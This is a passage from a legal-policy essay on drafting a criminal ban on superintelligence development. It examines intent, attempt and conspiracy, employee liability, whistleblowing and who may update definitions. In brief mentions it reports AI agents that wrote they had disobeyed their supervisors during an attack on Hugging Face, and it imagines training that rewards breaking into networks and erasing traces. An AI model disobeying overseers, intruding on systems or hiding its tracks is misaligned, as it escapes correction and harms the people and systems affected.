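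Others now use the term broadly too. NIST, the US standards agency, titles its general web page on AI *Super intelligence* (2017, last modified 30 September 2026) and describes its "super intelligence efforts" there, which include writing guidelines and testing. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, has renamed its AI policy programme "Super Intelligence Policy" (Hammond, *Announcing FAI's Super Intelligence Team*). Hammond uses the term for persistent, goal-directed agents that exceed human experts "along multiple dimensions" and may soon surpass people at everything. Many companies could already truthfully claim to sell such agents.

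A company that markets an ordinary chatbot as "superintelligence" is therefore probably innocent. Its advertising would matter only if it meant the word in the statutory sense. Meta, which named its AI division Meta Superintelligence Labs in 2025, is a harder case. According to Gizmodo, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that the best way to avoid the dangers of superintelligence is to "distribute it widely". This suggests a real plan to build something he calls superintelligence, but a prosecutor would still have to show that he meant an AI able to defeat the authorities rather than just a very good personal assistant.

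The opposite problem is a company that pursues superintelligence without mentioning it, as any sensible company would after a ban. It could call the same project an "autonomous research platform" and report only what its systems can do. According to GovAI, OpenAI reported in September 2026 that its systems routinely complete research tasks that would take its staff days. Such a report does not prove an intention to build superintelligence, but under ControlAI's draft a prosecutor could instead rely on an intention to automate AI research.

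### Plans, purchases and warnings

Internal documents are usually better evidence than public ones, because their authors are not trying to impress customers. In *United States v. Philip Morris* (2006), a civil case, a judge used decades of internal papers to find that tobacco companies had known about the dangers of smoking while denying them in public. Companies have since learned to be careful about what they write down. Google lost an antitrust case in 2024 even though it had trained employees not to create "bad" evidence, a practice the judge criticised.

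Hiring is weaker evidence of intent. A company that recruits twenty expert hackers may want to attack networks or to protect its own. Chip orders show the size of a project but not its aim, since a company can use the same chips to train a new model or to serve customers. Scher and colleagues propose that inspectors first determine whether the chips are being used for training or for serving customers.

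Training targets are much harder to explain away. In reinforcement learning, the developer writes a program that scores the model's attempts at a task. A manager can use a euphemism in a memo, but the program has to reward the ability the company wants, or the model will learn something else. If the program gives points for entering a network and deleting the records of the visit, the jury can reasonably infer that somebody wanted a model that does this. The defence might reply that the company was testing its own security, but would need documents to support that.

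Ignored warnings are the most useful evidence of recklessness. Some are already public. Croxton (2026) reports in *‘I was seriously wrong’* that experts think superintelligence could arrive as soon as 2027, which makes it difficult for a leading company to argue that the risk was unforeseeable. Others come from staff. Cappelletti quotes Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking for himself, who thinks the most likely outcome of the current path is "an existential catastrophe for humanity". General predictions like these prove little about a particular project, and an email reporting that one of its training runs had failed a safety test would be much stronger evidence.

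Using warnings as evidence could discourage people from giving them, because an engineer who warns the company and stays in the job also creates proof of their own awareness. To reduce this problem, ControlAI proposes requiring the Home Secretary to set up whistleblower protection and a scheme for reporting accidents. Immunity would be available to whistleblowers who acted in good faith and took reasonable steps to prevent breaches.

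Prosecutors may also find plans written by AI agents. Axios described messages in which OpenAI's agents wrote that they had disobeyed their supervisors during the attack on Hugging Face, but these messages are not evidence that OpenAI intended the attack. If a company lets agents choose their own research goals, there may be no human plan to find, and prosecutors would have to argue that letting the agents choose was reckless.

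Even with good evidence, a court has to decide whose intention counts as the company's. In *Tesco v Nattrass* (1971), the House of Lords held that a shop manager's fault was not Tesco's, because he was too junior to represent its "directing mind". Parliament has since extended companies' liability to the acts of senior managers, starting with economic crimes in 2023. American law is stricter, and in *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987) an appeals court let a jury add together what different employees knew. This would help if one team knew how well a model could hack and another knew how well it could manipulate people, but it would not show that any of them intended to build a superintelligence.

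### Whether a guilty mind can cure a vague definition

Supporters of a broadly worded ban can argue that requiring proof of intent makes up for an imprecise definition. If prosecutors have to prove that people meant to build a superintelligence, nobody will go to prison for breaking the ban unknowingly.

The Supreme Court accepted a version of this argument in *Screws v. United States* (1945). A Georgia sheriff, Claude Screws, and two other officers had beaten a Black prisoner, Robert Hall, to death. Prosecutors charged them under a law that prohibited "willfully" depriving people of their constitutional rights but did not list those rights. According to the leading opinion, the word "willfully" saved the law from being too vague because it limited the crime to people who meant to violate a right that the Constitution or the courts had already made definite. Three dissenting justices replied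 that requiring willfulness does not make a law clearer if nobody can know what it forbids.

Their reply is stronger against a ban on superintelligence, because a developer has no court decisions about superintelligence to look up. Officials in 1945 could look up many of the rights they had to respect, since courts had been deciding constitutional cases for well over a century.

Suppose a new system does excellent science, and the laboratory's director sincerely but wrongly believes it could never defeat a police force. If the crime requires knowledge that the system meets ControlAI's definition, the jury must acquit, and most developers could offer the same defence. A court could instead ask only whether the director knew the relevant features of the system, as in *Staples*. That test is harder to apply here because experts disagree about whether a system could cause serious damage to national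 security, whereas a rifle's ability to fire automatically is a clear fact.

Requiring proof of intent protects people who did not know their work was dangerous. It also makes the clearest cases easier to decide, since someone who writes that they want to build an AI no government could stop cannot claim that the law's wording was too vague. The requirement does less to prevent selective enforcement, because a prosecutor could still charge the executive who talks most about superintelligence and ignore a quieter competitor with a more capable model.

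Knowledge is much easier to prove when the law sets a numerical limit. The temporary pause in the American bill covers systems trained with 10²⁵ operations or more, as Stan reports, and a developer calculates how many operations training will take before ordering the chips. A permanent ban could make it a crime to exceed such a limit knowingly and without permission. It could then reserve the longest sentences for cases where the jury was sure that the defendant also meant to build a superintelligence.

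## Attempt, conspiracy and preparation

A law that prohibits only a finished superintelligence could not punish a company that police stop halfway through building one, and waiting for the company to finish could be disastrous. The European Union's AI Act has a similar gap. *The Problem with Defining an "AGI Ban" by Outcome* points out that the Act prohibits selling or deploying certain harmful AI systems but does not stop a company from building them internally.

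Criminal law can punish people before they finish a crime. Attempt covers people who try to commit one, and conspiracy covers people who agree to. Lawyers call these inchoate, or incomplete, offences. Some laws also punish preparation.

### One project under seven rules

Webb, an invented researcher in Cambridge, wants to build an AI that no government could stop. The project goes as follows:

1. In January, Webb works alone, comparing the prices of chips and electricity.
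2. In February, Webb's friend Ortiz agrees to help, and a week later they register a company.
3. In March, they hire thirty engineers. They tell five of them the real aim and the other 25 that the product is an office assistant.
4. In May, they buy 20,000 H100 chips.
5. Over the summer, the five engineers train small models to take over copies of government networks.
6. In October, the company starts a 100-day training run that would use about 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP.
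7. On day 40, inspectors switch it off.

The first six rows of the table assume a simple law that makes it a crime to build a superintelligence and treats the crime as complete only when the system exists.

| Rule | When someone first becomes guilty |
|---|---|
| The simple law alone | Never |
| Attempt, English law | October, when the large run starts |
| Attempt, US Model Penal Code | Summer, with the small experiments |
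| Conspiracy, US federal law | February, when they register the company |
| Conspiracy, English law | February, when Ortiz agrees |
| An offence of preparation | January, when Webb compares prices |
| Clause 7 of ControlAI's draft | March at the latest, when they hire engineers |

Some of these dates are open to argument, especially those for attempt.

### Trying and getting ready

Under the Criminal Attempts Act 1981, a person is guilty of an attempt if they intend to commit an offence and do something "more than merely preparatory" towards it. English courts have sometimes applied this test very generously to the accused. In *R v Campbell* (1991), police arrested a man about a yard from the door of a post office he had planned to rob. He was carrying an imitation gun and a threatening note. The Court of Appeal quashed his conviction for attempted robbery because he had not gone in. In *R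 v Geddes* (1996), the court asked whether the accused had actually tried to commit the offence or had only got ready to.

On that test, buying chips and running small experiments count as getting ready. Starting the large run probably counts as trying, but if Webb expected to need three large runs, each building on the last, the defence could argue that the first was also preparation. An English prosecutor might then have to wait for the final run, which could leave inspectors only a few weeks to stop it.

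The Model Penal Code requires a "substantial step" that strongly corroborates the accused's criminal purpose. This depends on how much the person has already done, while the English test depends more on how much is left to do. Campbell would probably have been guilty under the code, which lists lying in wait for a victim as an example of such a step. Buying 20,000 chips is weak evidence of criminal purpose, because ordinary AI companies buy them too. Training models to take over government networks is much stronger evidence of Webb's purpose.

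The code also encourages people to stop, by giving a defence to anyone who voluntarily and completely gives up the plan. Webb could not use this defence, because inspectors stopped him. English law has no such defence once an attempt has begun. If Webb had changed his mind on day 20 and deleted everything, he would still be guilty, though a judge could reduce his sentence. A ban on superintelligence would do better to follow the American code here, because persuading a developer to abandon a run is more important than convicting one who has already abandoned it.

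The United States has no general federal law of attempt, so Congress has to include attempt in each offence. According to Sanders and Casar's summary, their bill would do so by penalising anyone who "attempts to violate or circumvent" its pauses and prohibitions. The word "circumvent" could cover people who obey the law. A company that keeps a training run at 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP to stay below the 10²⁵ threshold for the pause is arguably circumventing it, even though staying below the threshold is how a company would comply.

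### Agreeing, and preparing alone

In English law, conspiracy is complete as soon as two people agree to commit a crime and intend to carry it out. US federal law usually also requires one of them to act to further the plan, but the act can be trivial and legal, such as registering a company. The 25 engineers who believe they are building an office assistant have not joined the conspiracy, because they have not agreed to build a superintelligence.

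Conspiracy requires at least two people, so Webb could not commit it alone. In *R v McDonnell* (1966), an English judge ruled that a director who ran a company single-handedly could not conspire with the company. By the same reasoning, a founder who used a thousand AI agents instead of thirty engineers would have nobody to conspire with. Conspiracy law will become less useful against AI projects as they need fewer people.

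British terrorism law had a similar gap. Parliament closed it after the London bombings of July 2005, as Lowe describes in *Preparation of Terrorist Acts, Section 5 Terrorism Act 2006*. According to the official notes to the Terrorism Act 2006, attempt did not cover preparation, and conspiracy required an agreement. Both also required a specific planned offence, not just a general intention to commit terrorism.

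Section 5 of the Terrorism Act 2006 removes all these requirements. Anyone who intends to commit acts of terrorism, or to help someone else do so, is guilty if they engage in "any conduct in preparation" for carrying out that intention. They need not have chosen a target. The maximum sentence is life. In 2009 a jury convicted Andrew Ibrahim, a student in Bristol, under this section. He had made explosives and a suicide vest and visited a shopping centre, apparently alone, but had not yet tried to attack anyone.

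An equivalent offence for superintelligence would cover Webb in January, before Webb had a partner or a training method. But Webb's only visible conduct would be compiling a spreadsheet of chip prices. Explosives and a suicide vest are strong evidence of intent, whereas thousands of innocent people compare chip prices. The case would depend almost entirely on proof of Webb's intention, and a prosecution based on a diary and a spreadsheet comes close to punishing someone for their thoughts.

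### If the method could never have worked

Webb and Ortiz would be guilty of an attempt even if 100 days of training would have produced only a mediocre chatbot. Under the Criminal Attempts Act, a person can be guilty "even though the facts are such that the commission of the offence is impossible", and the court judges them on the facts as they believed them to be. The Act also extended the law of conspiracy to crimes that cannot succeed, and the Model Penal Code takes much the same approach.

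Mohammed Ali, a programmer from Liverpool, tried to buy the poison ricin online from an undercover FBI agent posing as a seller. The agent sent him harmless powder hidden in a toy car, but in 2015 a jury still convicted Ali of attempting to possess a chemical weapon.

This rule helps prosecutors more with superintelligence than with poison, because a chemist can test a powder but no expert can reliably predict what an unfinished model would have been able to do. To prove an attempt, the prosecution would only need to prove that Webb believed the run would produce an AI able to defeat the authorities, not that it would have done so.

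However, the rule also covers a teenager who believes that a program on a laptop will take over the world. The Model Penal Code lets a judge reduce the charge, or in extreme cases dismiss it, if the conduct was so unlikely to succeed that neither it nor the person was dangerous. English law relies on prosecutors to drop cases that are not in the public interest. A ban should include the Model Penal Code's safeguard, because AI attracts many people with ambitious plans but little ability to carry them out.

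Unlike some mistakes about the facts, wrongly believing that an act is illegal does not make it a crime. In *R v Taaffe* (1984), a man smuggled packages into England that he thought contained foreign currency, which he wrongly believed was illegal to import. The packages contained cannabis, but the House of Lords held that he was not guilty of knowingly smuggling it. Similarly, a developer who wrongly thinks the law bans all chatbots does not commit a crime by building one.

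A vague definition can make it hard to tell whether someone has made a mistake of fact or a mistake of law. Suppose Ortiz writes, "This will be a superintelligence," about a system that will be excellent at science but unable to threaten the police. That sentence could reflect either mistake. If Ortiz thinks the system could defeat the police, the mistake is one of fact, and Ortiz could be guilty of an attempt. If Ortiz thinks the law covers any AI that is excellent at science, the mistake is one of law, and Ortiz is innocent.

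### An attempt to engage in activities designed to facilitate

ControlAI avoids many of these problems by making early work a complete offence. Clause 7 also covers activities designed to facilitate development, so prosecutors would not have to decide whether Webb had done enough to be guilty of an attempt. Hiring engineers plainly counts as such an activity, and registering the company arguably does too.

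The general law of attempt would still apply to this offence, because the Criminal Attempts Act covers almost every crime that can go to a jury. The result has four layers:

1. developing a superintelligence
2. facilitating its development
3. engaging in activities designed to facilitate it
4. attempting to engage in those activities

An engineer who tries to start an experiment to improve a hacking agent, but can't because the server is down, might be guilty at the fourth layer, even if the experiment might have made the agent only slightly better at one skill. An attempt carries the same maximum sentence as the full offence, so the engineer could in theory face life imprisonment. Two colleagues who agree over lunch to run the experiment the following week could be guilty of conspiracy.

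Lawmakers and judges have usually been wary of stacking offences like this. Under the Criminal Attempts Act, nobody can be guilty of attempting to conspire or to aid and abet someone else's crime. In *R v Déry* (2006), two men had discussed stealing some liquor but had not agreed to it. The Supreme Court of Canada acquitted them of attempting to conspire, partly because their talk was too remote from any theft. ControlAI's wording avoids the British limit on attempts to help by making facilitation an offence in its own right instead of a form of aiding and abetting, so a prosecutor can charge someone with attempting it.

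ControlAI could reply that a remote risk of catastrophe deserves more attention than a remote risk of stolen liquor. That is a good reason to punish early work, but clause 7 already does so without the fourth layer. A drafter could add a sentence excluding attempt and conspiracy from the facilitation offence. Attempting or conspiring to develop a superintelligence would still be an offence, so the exclusion would not help Webb and Ortiz.

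### Biological and nuclear weapons

Weapons law shows how early a serious offence can begin. Neither Britain nor the United States waits for a finished weapon.

| | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Biological Weapons Act 1974: developing, producing, stockpiling, acquiring or keeping them | Title 18, section 175: much the same acts, and attempting, threatening or conspiring to commit them |
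| Nuclear weapons | Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Act 2001: developing them, or helping someone else to | Atomic Energy Act: knowingly taking part in their development, and attempting or conspiring to |

Congress wrote attempt and conspiracy into both American offences, while Parliament relied on the general law. The British nuclear offence is the closest precedent for ControlAI's ban on facilitation. It covers any act that facilitates someone else's development of the ability to produce a nuclear weapon, but only if the person who commits the act knows or has reason to believe that it will have that effect.

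American nuclear law is also harsher than Sanders and Casar's comparison suggests. Unlawfully developing an atomic weapon carries at least 25 years in prison, while helping a "foreign terrorist power" with a nuclear weapons programme carries at most 20.

These laws can apply at an early stage because they permit legitimate work. The Biological Weapons Act allows germs and toxins in types and quantities that have a peaceful justification, so a laboratory can grow anthrax to test a vaccine. The nuclear offence exempts work that the government has authorised. The main offence in ControlAI's draft has neither exception.

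Even with such exceptions, early liability can harm innocent people. Steve Kurtz, an American artist and professor, used laboratory equipment in his art. Police noticed it when they came to his home after his wife's death in 2004, and federal agents investigated him for bioterrorism, although his bacteria were generally considered harmless. A grand jury charged him only with mail and wire fraud over how he had obtained the bacteria, and a judge dismissed the case in 2008, four years after the investigation began.

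### What an engineer would have to show

Clause 22 treats anyone who contributes to another person's offence as having committed it, and leaves them to raise their lack of intention as part of a defence. English prosecutors must normally prove that a helper intended to assist or encourage the crime (*R v Jogee*, 2016).

A defendant must satisfy all three parts of the defence. The table shows how the defence applies to four of Webb's employees.

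| Employee | No intention to take part? | Could not reasonably have known? | Took all reasonable steps? | Defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asked about the aim and received convincing forged plans | Yes | Yes | Yes | Succeeds |
| Believed the office assistant story and never asked | Yes | Probably | Doubtful | Uncertain |
| Saw the bill for 20,000 chips, had doubts and said nothing | Yes | No | No | Fails |
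| Learned the truth and stayed a month to collect evidence | Arguable | No | Arguable | Fails |

The words "would or might" make the second part even harder to prove. Employees must show that they could not reasonably have known that their work *might* contribute to an offence, and almost any engineer at a leading AI company knows that it might.

Changing "and" to "or" would make the defence too easy, because Webb's finance director could escape conviction by denying any intention while ignoring obvious signs. It would be better to keep the present defence for directors and senior managers, who can demand answers, and to require the prosecution to prove that junior staff knew the project's aim. ControlAI tells judges to consider an offender's role and seniority only at sentencing, after a junior engineer has already been convicted.

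The employee who stayed to collect evidence would need the draft's protection for whistleblowers. Clause 24 grants immunity from prosecution "under this Part", which means Part 4, on enforcement, but the ban on development is in Part 2. Because clause 22 is in Part 4, a court might extend the immunity to people charged as participants, but someone charged directly under clause 7 could have none. ControlAI probably meant "under this Act", and replacing "Part" with "Act" would fix the
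problem.

### Reporting an accident

Clause 23 would require the Home Secretary to create a scheme for people who report their own accidents, such as a model that unexpectedly becomes good at hacking. The scheme is meant to stop fear of prosecution from discouraging such reports. Someone who helps to expose another person's offence could also have their own liability reduced if they came forward before becoming the subject of a related investigation.

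How much protection a company needs depends on its chance of getting caught. If it expects a £100 million fine if inspectors discover the accident, and thinks there is a 10% chance that they will, staying silent costs it £10 million on average. If it cares only about money, it will report the accident only if the scheme cuts the fine by more than 90%. A modest discount would achieve little unless inspections were frequent.

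ControlAI's scheme protects a company from punishment only if it took the prescribed precautions. This stops a careless company from escaping punishment just by reporting an accident, but it also gives a company that forgot a precaution a reason to hide an accident that inspectors may most need to know about. The scheme could partly reduce the punishment for such companies instead of giving them no protection.

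The ban would take effect three months after the bill became law, but the Home Secretary would have six months to set up the protected reporting scheme. For up to three months, developers could commit offences that nobody had a protected way to report.

### When part of the work is abroad

Clause 38 applies if a substantial part of the work takes place in the country, so Webb could not avoid the ban by putting the chips in Norway while all thirty engineers worked in Cambridge. An American investor who chose the project's objectives could also be liable, because the clause covers people abroad who direct or materially influence work inside the country.

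If Webb moved the company to Norway and left two engineers in Cambridge, they would be about 7% of the engineering staff. A court might decide that this was not substantial, but it might decide otherwise if they had designed the training method. If everyone left, nobody would commit an offence under the draft, even if they were all British citizens. The Biological Weapons Act is stricter, since it applies to British nationals and companies anywhere in the world. Section 175 likewise covers offences that Americans commit abroad.

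Conspiracy law would not fill the gap. English courts can try people who agree in England to commit a crime in another country, but generally only if the act is also a crime there. Without a Norwegian ban, Webb and Ortiz could agree in Cambridge to build a superintelligence in Oslo without committing conspiracy. They could still be liable if they organised the project from Cambridge, because organisational steps count under clause 38. Extending the ban to British nationals abroad would be simple and has good precedents, but it would not cover foreign developers.

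### Deterrence and the junior staff

The best argument for making employees liable is that a large project cannot work without them. Webb can ignore the law more easily than thirty engineers can, most of whom could find another job. If prison is a real possibility, some will refuse to join and others will leave, which may stop the project before an inspector hears of it.

But the same threat can keep employees quiet. If each of the thirty engineers independently has a 5% chance of reporting the project, the chance that at least one reports it is 79% (1 − 0.95³⁰). If fear of incriminating themselves cuts each engineer's chance to 0.5%, the overall chance falls to 14%. These figures are invented, and engineers who talk to each other don't decide independently, but the example shows how a ban could make a secret project much less likely to be exposed by frightening the people best placed to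 report it.

Broad liability also discourages lawful work. A doctoral student who wants to study how models plan can't afford a legal opinion on whether the work "might" contribute to an offence. It is safer to study something else or leave Britain, and some of those who leave will be safety researchers. The words "or might" are much less likely to deter Webb, who already intends to break the law.

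A licensing rule would give employees clearer notice. The American bill includes parts of one. According to Roll Call, companies would have to submit their plans before development, and Stan reports that anyone building or selling advanced AI would need a charter from the new department. If training without permission were itself a crime, Webb would be guilty on the first day of the October run, whether or not the method could have worked. If the department also published a register of approved runs, any of the 25 engineers who had been told about an office assistant could check it before starting work.

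## Who may update the definition

A compute limit or a list of dangerous skills will go out of date, so a ban has to specify who may change each part. Laws and treaties usually put a stable principle in the main text and the details in an annex or regulations, which are easier to change. For example, a British Act makes it a crime to drive with more than the prescribed amount of alcohol in the body, and a minister can change the amount by regulations. In a ban on superintelligence, the definition would be the principle, and the compute limit and list of skills would be the details.

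### What each draft leaves to officials

| Draft | Hard to change | Easier to change | Who can make the easier changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI's bill | Definition of superintelligence | Lists of precursors, precautions for developers | Home Secretary |
| Scher and colleagues' agreement | Purposes, governance and probably the definition | Compute limits, size of unmonitored clusters, research restrictions | Technical body, subject to an American or Chinese veto |
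| Sanders-Casar bill | Definition of superintelligence | Safety rules for advanced AI | Department of Artificial Intelligence |

Under ControlAI's draft, the Home Secretary could not change clause 3, which defines superintelligence, but could widen the crime by adding to the list of precursor skills. If the Home Secretary added long-term planning, deliberately making an AI materially better at it would carry up to life imprisonment, as the draft already provides for hacking. The only limit on new skills is that greater proficiency must be "reasonably regarded as indicative of proximity to an ASI system". Long-term planning would probably qualify, and mathematics might too.

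Parliament would have more control over the list of skills than the list of resources. Adding a skill would need the affirmative procedure, in which both Houses must vote for the regulations. Adding a resource would need only the negative procedure, in which regulations stay in force unless either House votes against them, normally within 40 days.

The draft seems to contain a mistake about new accelerants, the lines of research that nobody may pursue. Clause 6(5) requires the affirmative procedure for regulations "under subsection (5)", which is a reference to itself, but the power to add accelerants is in subsection (4). Read literally, this would let a minister create a crime punishable by life imprisonment without a vote in either House. A court might correct the error, since the House of Lords held in *Inco Europe v First Choice Distribution* (2000) that judges can fix obvious drafting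 mistakes, but changing the reference to subsection (4) now would be much easier.

Scher and colleagues divide the power between a Coalition Technical Body and an Executive Council, whose first members would be the United States and China. The technical body would test models that developers had trained legally, to find out what a given amount of computing could now achieve, and would propose new limits. Either council member could veto them. If waiting would be dangerous, the body's Director-General could immediately change the compute limits, the permitted size of unmonitored clusters or the boundaries of restricted research. The change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it.

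Changes to the agreement's purposes or governance require an amendment. Changing the definition of superintelligence probably does too, because the technical body may change only the definitions it needs to carry out particular articles. An amendment takes effect as soon as the council's members agree on it. Other countries can recommend amendments and attend a review conference every three years, but they have no vote. A country outside the council, such as Japan, could therefore be bound by a definition it had opposed. It could withdraw with 12 months' notice, but it would first have to give up or disable its large chip clusters.

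Under the American bill, the new department would write the rules with scientific and technical advice from a board, Roll Call reports. According to the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders' *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary*, the department would monitor frontier systems at every stage and supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, such as resisting shutdown, and the destruction of any superintelligence. The summary does not mention a power to change the definition, so presumably only Congress could change it.

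The department would nevertheless control how long the pause on advanced AI lasted. Stan reports that the pause would end when the department was fully staffed and had set clear rules. A president could therefore prolong the pause by leaving posts empty, or shorten it by filling them quickly and approving lenient rules.

Hawley and Blumenthal would leave more to Congress. According to MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act*, their bill would give officials 360 days to send Congress a detailed recommendation for overseeing advanced AI. Congress could take much longer to act on it. Cappelletti reports that lawmakers have struggled to agree even on AI rules much less sweeping than a ban.

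### How existing bodies change technical rules

The European Union's AI Act has its threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in the main text, but the European Commission can change the number as training methods and hardware improve. The procedure has five steps:

1. The Commission drafts the change and consults experts chosen by the member states.
2. It normally publishes the draft for four weeks of public comment.
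3. It adopts the change and sends it to the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments.
4. Either of them can block the change within three months, or extend the period by another three.
5. If neither objects, the change takes effect.

A scientific panel, whose members must be independent of AI developers, advises on which models pose serious risks. The panel cannot change the threshold, but it can alert the Commission to a particular model below it. The Commission can then impose the extra duties on that model's developer without changing the rules for everybody else.

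The European Commission cannot amend the AI Act's list of banned practices on its own. It can propose an addition, but the Parliament and the Council have to pass it as a new law. The EU's treaties let legislators delegate only the "non-essential elements" of a law, so a European ban on superintelligence would probably also have to leave changes to its definition to the Parliament and the Council.

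Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a single country can block an amendment by voting against it, but technical changes to the treaty's lists of chemicals follow a separate procedure. When a country proposes a technical change, the head of the treaty's inspection body has 60 days to evaluate it, and the body's Executive Council has 90 days to make a recommendation. If the council supports the change and no country objects within another 90 days, the change takes effect 180 days after the official notice of approval. If a country objects, the conference of all members decides, by a two-thirds majority if necessary.

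The United States, Canada and the Netherlands used this procedure in October 2018 to propose listing two families of Novichok nerve agents. After an objection, the proposal went to the conference, which approved it in November 2019, and the change took effect in June 2020. The agents were already illegal as weapons during those 20 months because the treaty's purpose test covered them. A compute limit has no such general rule to back it up unless the drafter adds one.

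The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, has a faster procedure. Expert panels assess the science and the available substitutes at least every four years. Governments can then agree on an "adjustment", such as an earlier deadline for phasing out a chemical already on the list. They must circulate proposals six months before the meeting. If they cannot reach consensus, a two-thirds majority can decide, provided it includes most of the developing countries voting and most of the other countries voting. The adjustment takes effect without ratification six months after official notification and binds every member, including those that voted against it.

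In September 2007, governments used an adjustment to the Montreal Protocol to move up the phase-out of refrigerants called HCFCs, by ten years in developing countries. The change took effect the following May. Adding a new group of chemicals takes longer because it requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. Governments agreed in October 2016 to add HFCs, another group of refrigerants, but the amendment did not take effect until January 2019, and the United States did not ratify it until 2022. An AI treaty could use a similar division, with adjustments to lower a compute limit and amendments to cover a kind of AI that hardly needs special chips.

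International drug law separates scientific questions from political ones. Under the UN's 1971 Convention on Psychotropic Substances, a World Health Organization committee assesses how harmful and addictive a drug is and whether it has medical uses. The UN Commission on Narcotic Drugs, made up of 53 governments, must accept those findings but may weigh economic and social factors before it votes. A decision to control a drug requires a two-thirds majority and takes full effect 180 days after notification. The committee reviewed mephedrone, a stimulant, in June 2014, and the Commission listed it in March 2015, almost five years after Britain had banned it.

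For superintelligence, scientists could similarly determine what a model can do, and governments could decide whether to prohibit the model. These roles would be harder to keep separate than they are for drugs, because experts disagree more about what a model's test results prove.

### How much AI improves while officials deliberate

American drug law also has an emergency procedure, which takes 30 days. The table compares it with the other procedures, using Epoch AI's estimate that AI gains 14 points a year on its capability index.

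| Procedure | Time taken | AI progress in that time |
|---|---|---|
| American emergency drug order | 30 days | 1 point |
| EU compute threshold, after drafting and without an extension | About 4 months | 5 points |
| HCFC adjustment, from the deadline for proposals | 14 months | 16 points |
| UN listing of mephedrone, from the expert review | At least 15 months | 18 points |
| Novichok listing, from the first proposal | 20 months | 23 points |

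Diplomats designed these procedures for chemicals, which do not become more potent during a review. During a process as slow as the Novichok listing, AI would gain almost twice the number of points that separate GPT-5 from Claude Fable 5. If training became six times as efficient each year, a compute limit that took 20 months to change would by then allow developers to train models that had originally needed 20 times as much computing as the limit.

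Scher and colleagues' thirty-day emergency power is fast enough, but the council would then have a month to agree on a permanent change. ControlAI's draft requires the Home Secretary to review the case for the precautions at least every six months, and AI would gain about seven points in that time. Neither schedule would keep up if progress became much faster, which is one reason to build a margin into the limit.

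### How far Congress can delegate

Daniel and Lyrissa Touby made a designer drug called Euphoria, which the Drug Enforcement Administration had temporarily banned. Congress had set the penalties itself and had authorised such bans, for up to 18 months, when they were necessary to avoid an "imminent hazard to the public safety". Officials had to consider how people were abusing the drug and what risk it posed to public health, and publish 30 days' notice.

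In *Touby v. United States* (1991), the defendants argued that only Congress could decide what was a crime. Under the nondelegation doctrine, Congress may not give away its power to make laws, but it may let officials fill in the details if it gives them an "intelligible principle" to follow. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the defendants' convictions. It did not decide whether Congress must give more specific guidance when officials define crimes, because the guidance in the law at issue was specific enough either way.

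The Supreme Court has used the nondelegation doctrine to strike down laws in only two cases, both in 1935. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), it again applied the lenient test, by six votes to three, but some justices want a stricter one. Dissenting in *Gundy v. United States* (2019), Justice Neil Gorsuch objected to letting the Attorney General decide which past sex offenders a criminal law covered. A statute that let a department define "superintelligence" and carried prison terms of up to 20 years would give those justices a good opportunity to tighten the test.

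A drafter could reduce this risk by copying the constraints in *Touby*. The law might allow the department to lower a compute limit only after publishing evidence that models below that limit had shown a listed dangerous ability. Congress would set the penalties, and the new limit would expire after 18 months unless the department completed a fuller procedure.

The department could not safely rely on reinterpreting the statute instead. Under the *Chevron* doctrine of 1984, courts accepted an agency's reasonable interpretation of an unclear law. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), which requires judges to decide for themselves what a law means. This changes less for criminal laws, because the Court had already said in *Abramski v. United States* (2014) that it had never held the government's reading of a criminal law to deserve deference.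 *Loper Bright* also recognises that Congress may expressly authorise an agency to define a term, so if Congress wants officials to set a number, it should say so in the statute.

Two weeks before *Loper Bright*, the Court held in *Garland v. Cargill* (2024) that the statutory definition of a machine gun did not cover bump stocks, devices that help a semi-automatic rifle fire almost as fast as a machine gun. The federal firearms agency had repeatedly ruled that most bump stocks were legal. After a gunman used them in the 2017 Las Vegas mass shooting, the agency reclassified them as machine guns and gave owners 90 days to destroy them or hand them in. An AI department that stretched the word "superintelligence" after an accident could lose in court the same way.

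An international body's decisions may also be unenforceable in American courts. In *NRDC v. EPA* (2006), a federal appeals court ruled on pesticide exemptions that members of the Montreal Protocol had agreed on years after the United States ratified the treaty. It held that the exemptions were not law that American courts could enforce, partly because treating them as law would raise doubts about delegating power to an international body. If Scher and colleagues' technical body lowered its main limit to 10²³ FLOP, an American prosecutor probably couldn't enforce the new limit until Congress, or an agency that Congress had authorised, adopted it.

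### Scrutiny of British regulations

The British Parliament can delegate as much power to ministers as it likes, so the main safeguard is its scrutiny of how they use it. MPs and peers can usually accept or reject regulations but not amend them, and they almost always accept them. The House of Commons last annulled regulations under the negative procedure in 1979, over the price of paraffin.

The courts provide another check. They can quash regulations that go beyond the power Parliament gave the minister, and under *Boddington v British Transport Police* (1998) defendants in criminal trials can usually argue that the regulations are invalid for the same reason. If the Home Secretary listed mathematics as a precursor skill, a developer could argue that being better at mathematics does not indicate that an AI is close to superintelligence as clause 3 defines it. But a developer who relied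 on this argument at trial would risk a life sentence if the court disagreed.

In a 2020 advisory opinion, the European Court of Human Rights accepted that a criminal law may refer to rules made elsewhere. People must be able to foresee what the law and the rules together prohibit, and the rules must not extend the offence beyond what the main law describes. Adding a skill to the definition would probably meet this standard if the skill clearly fits ControlAI's general description, but might not if it hardly fits.

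### Experts, companies and ministers

A technical body can understand a new training method much faster than a legislature can. But few people outside the leading companies have managed a large training run, so many of the best-qualified experts will have worked for those companies, own shares in them or hope to return.

Industry experts have sometimes made regulation work better. Engineers from chemical and electronics companies served on the Montreal Protocol's technical panels and helped find substitutes for the chemicals that governments were phasing out. Some of their employers expected to profit from selling the substitutes, but an AI company whose plans depend on building superintelligence has no obvious substitute to sell. A ban could require companies to give evidence to the expert board but exclude anyone with a financial interest in those companies from voting. Publishing the board's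 advice, including any dissent, would make improper influence easier to notice.

Ministers can also put pressure on experts or ignore them. In 2009 the British government moved cannabis into a stricter legal category against the advice of its drugs council. The council's chairman, David Nutt, kept criticising government policy on drugs, and the Home Secretary dismissed him that October. ControlAI's draft would give the Home Secretary power over the lists of precursors. It requires the minister to have regard to the best scientific evidence when setting precautions, but it does not create an expert body to advise on the lists or the precautions.

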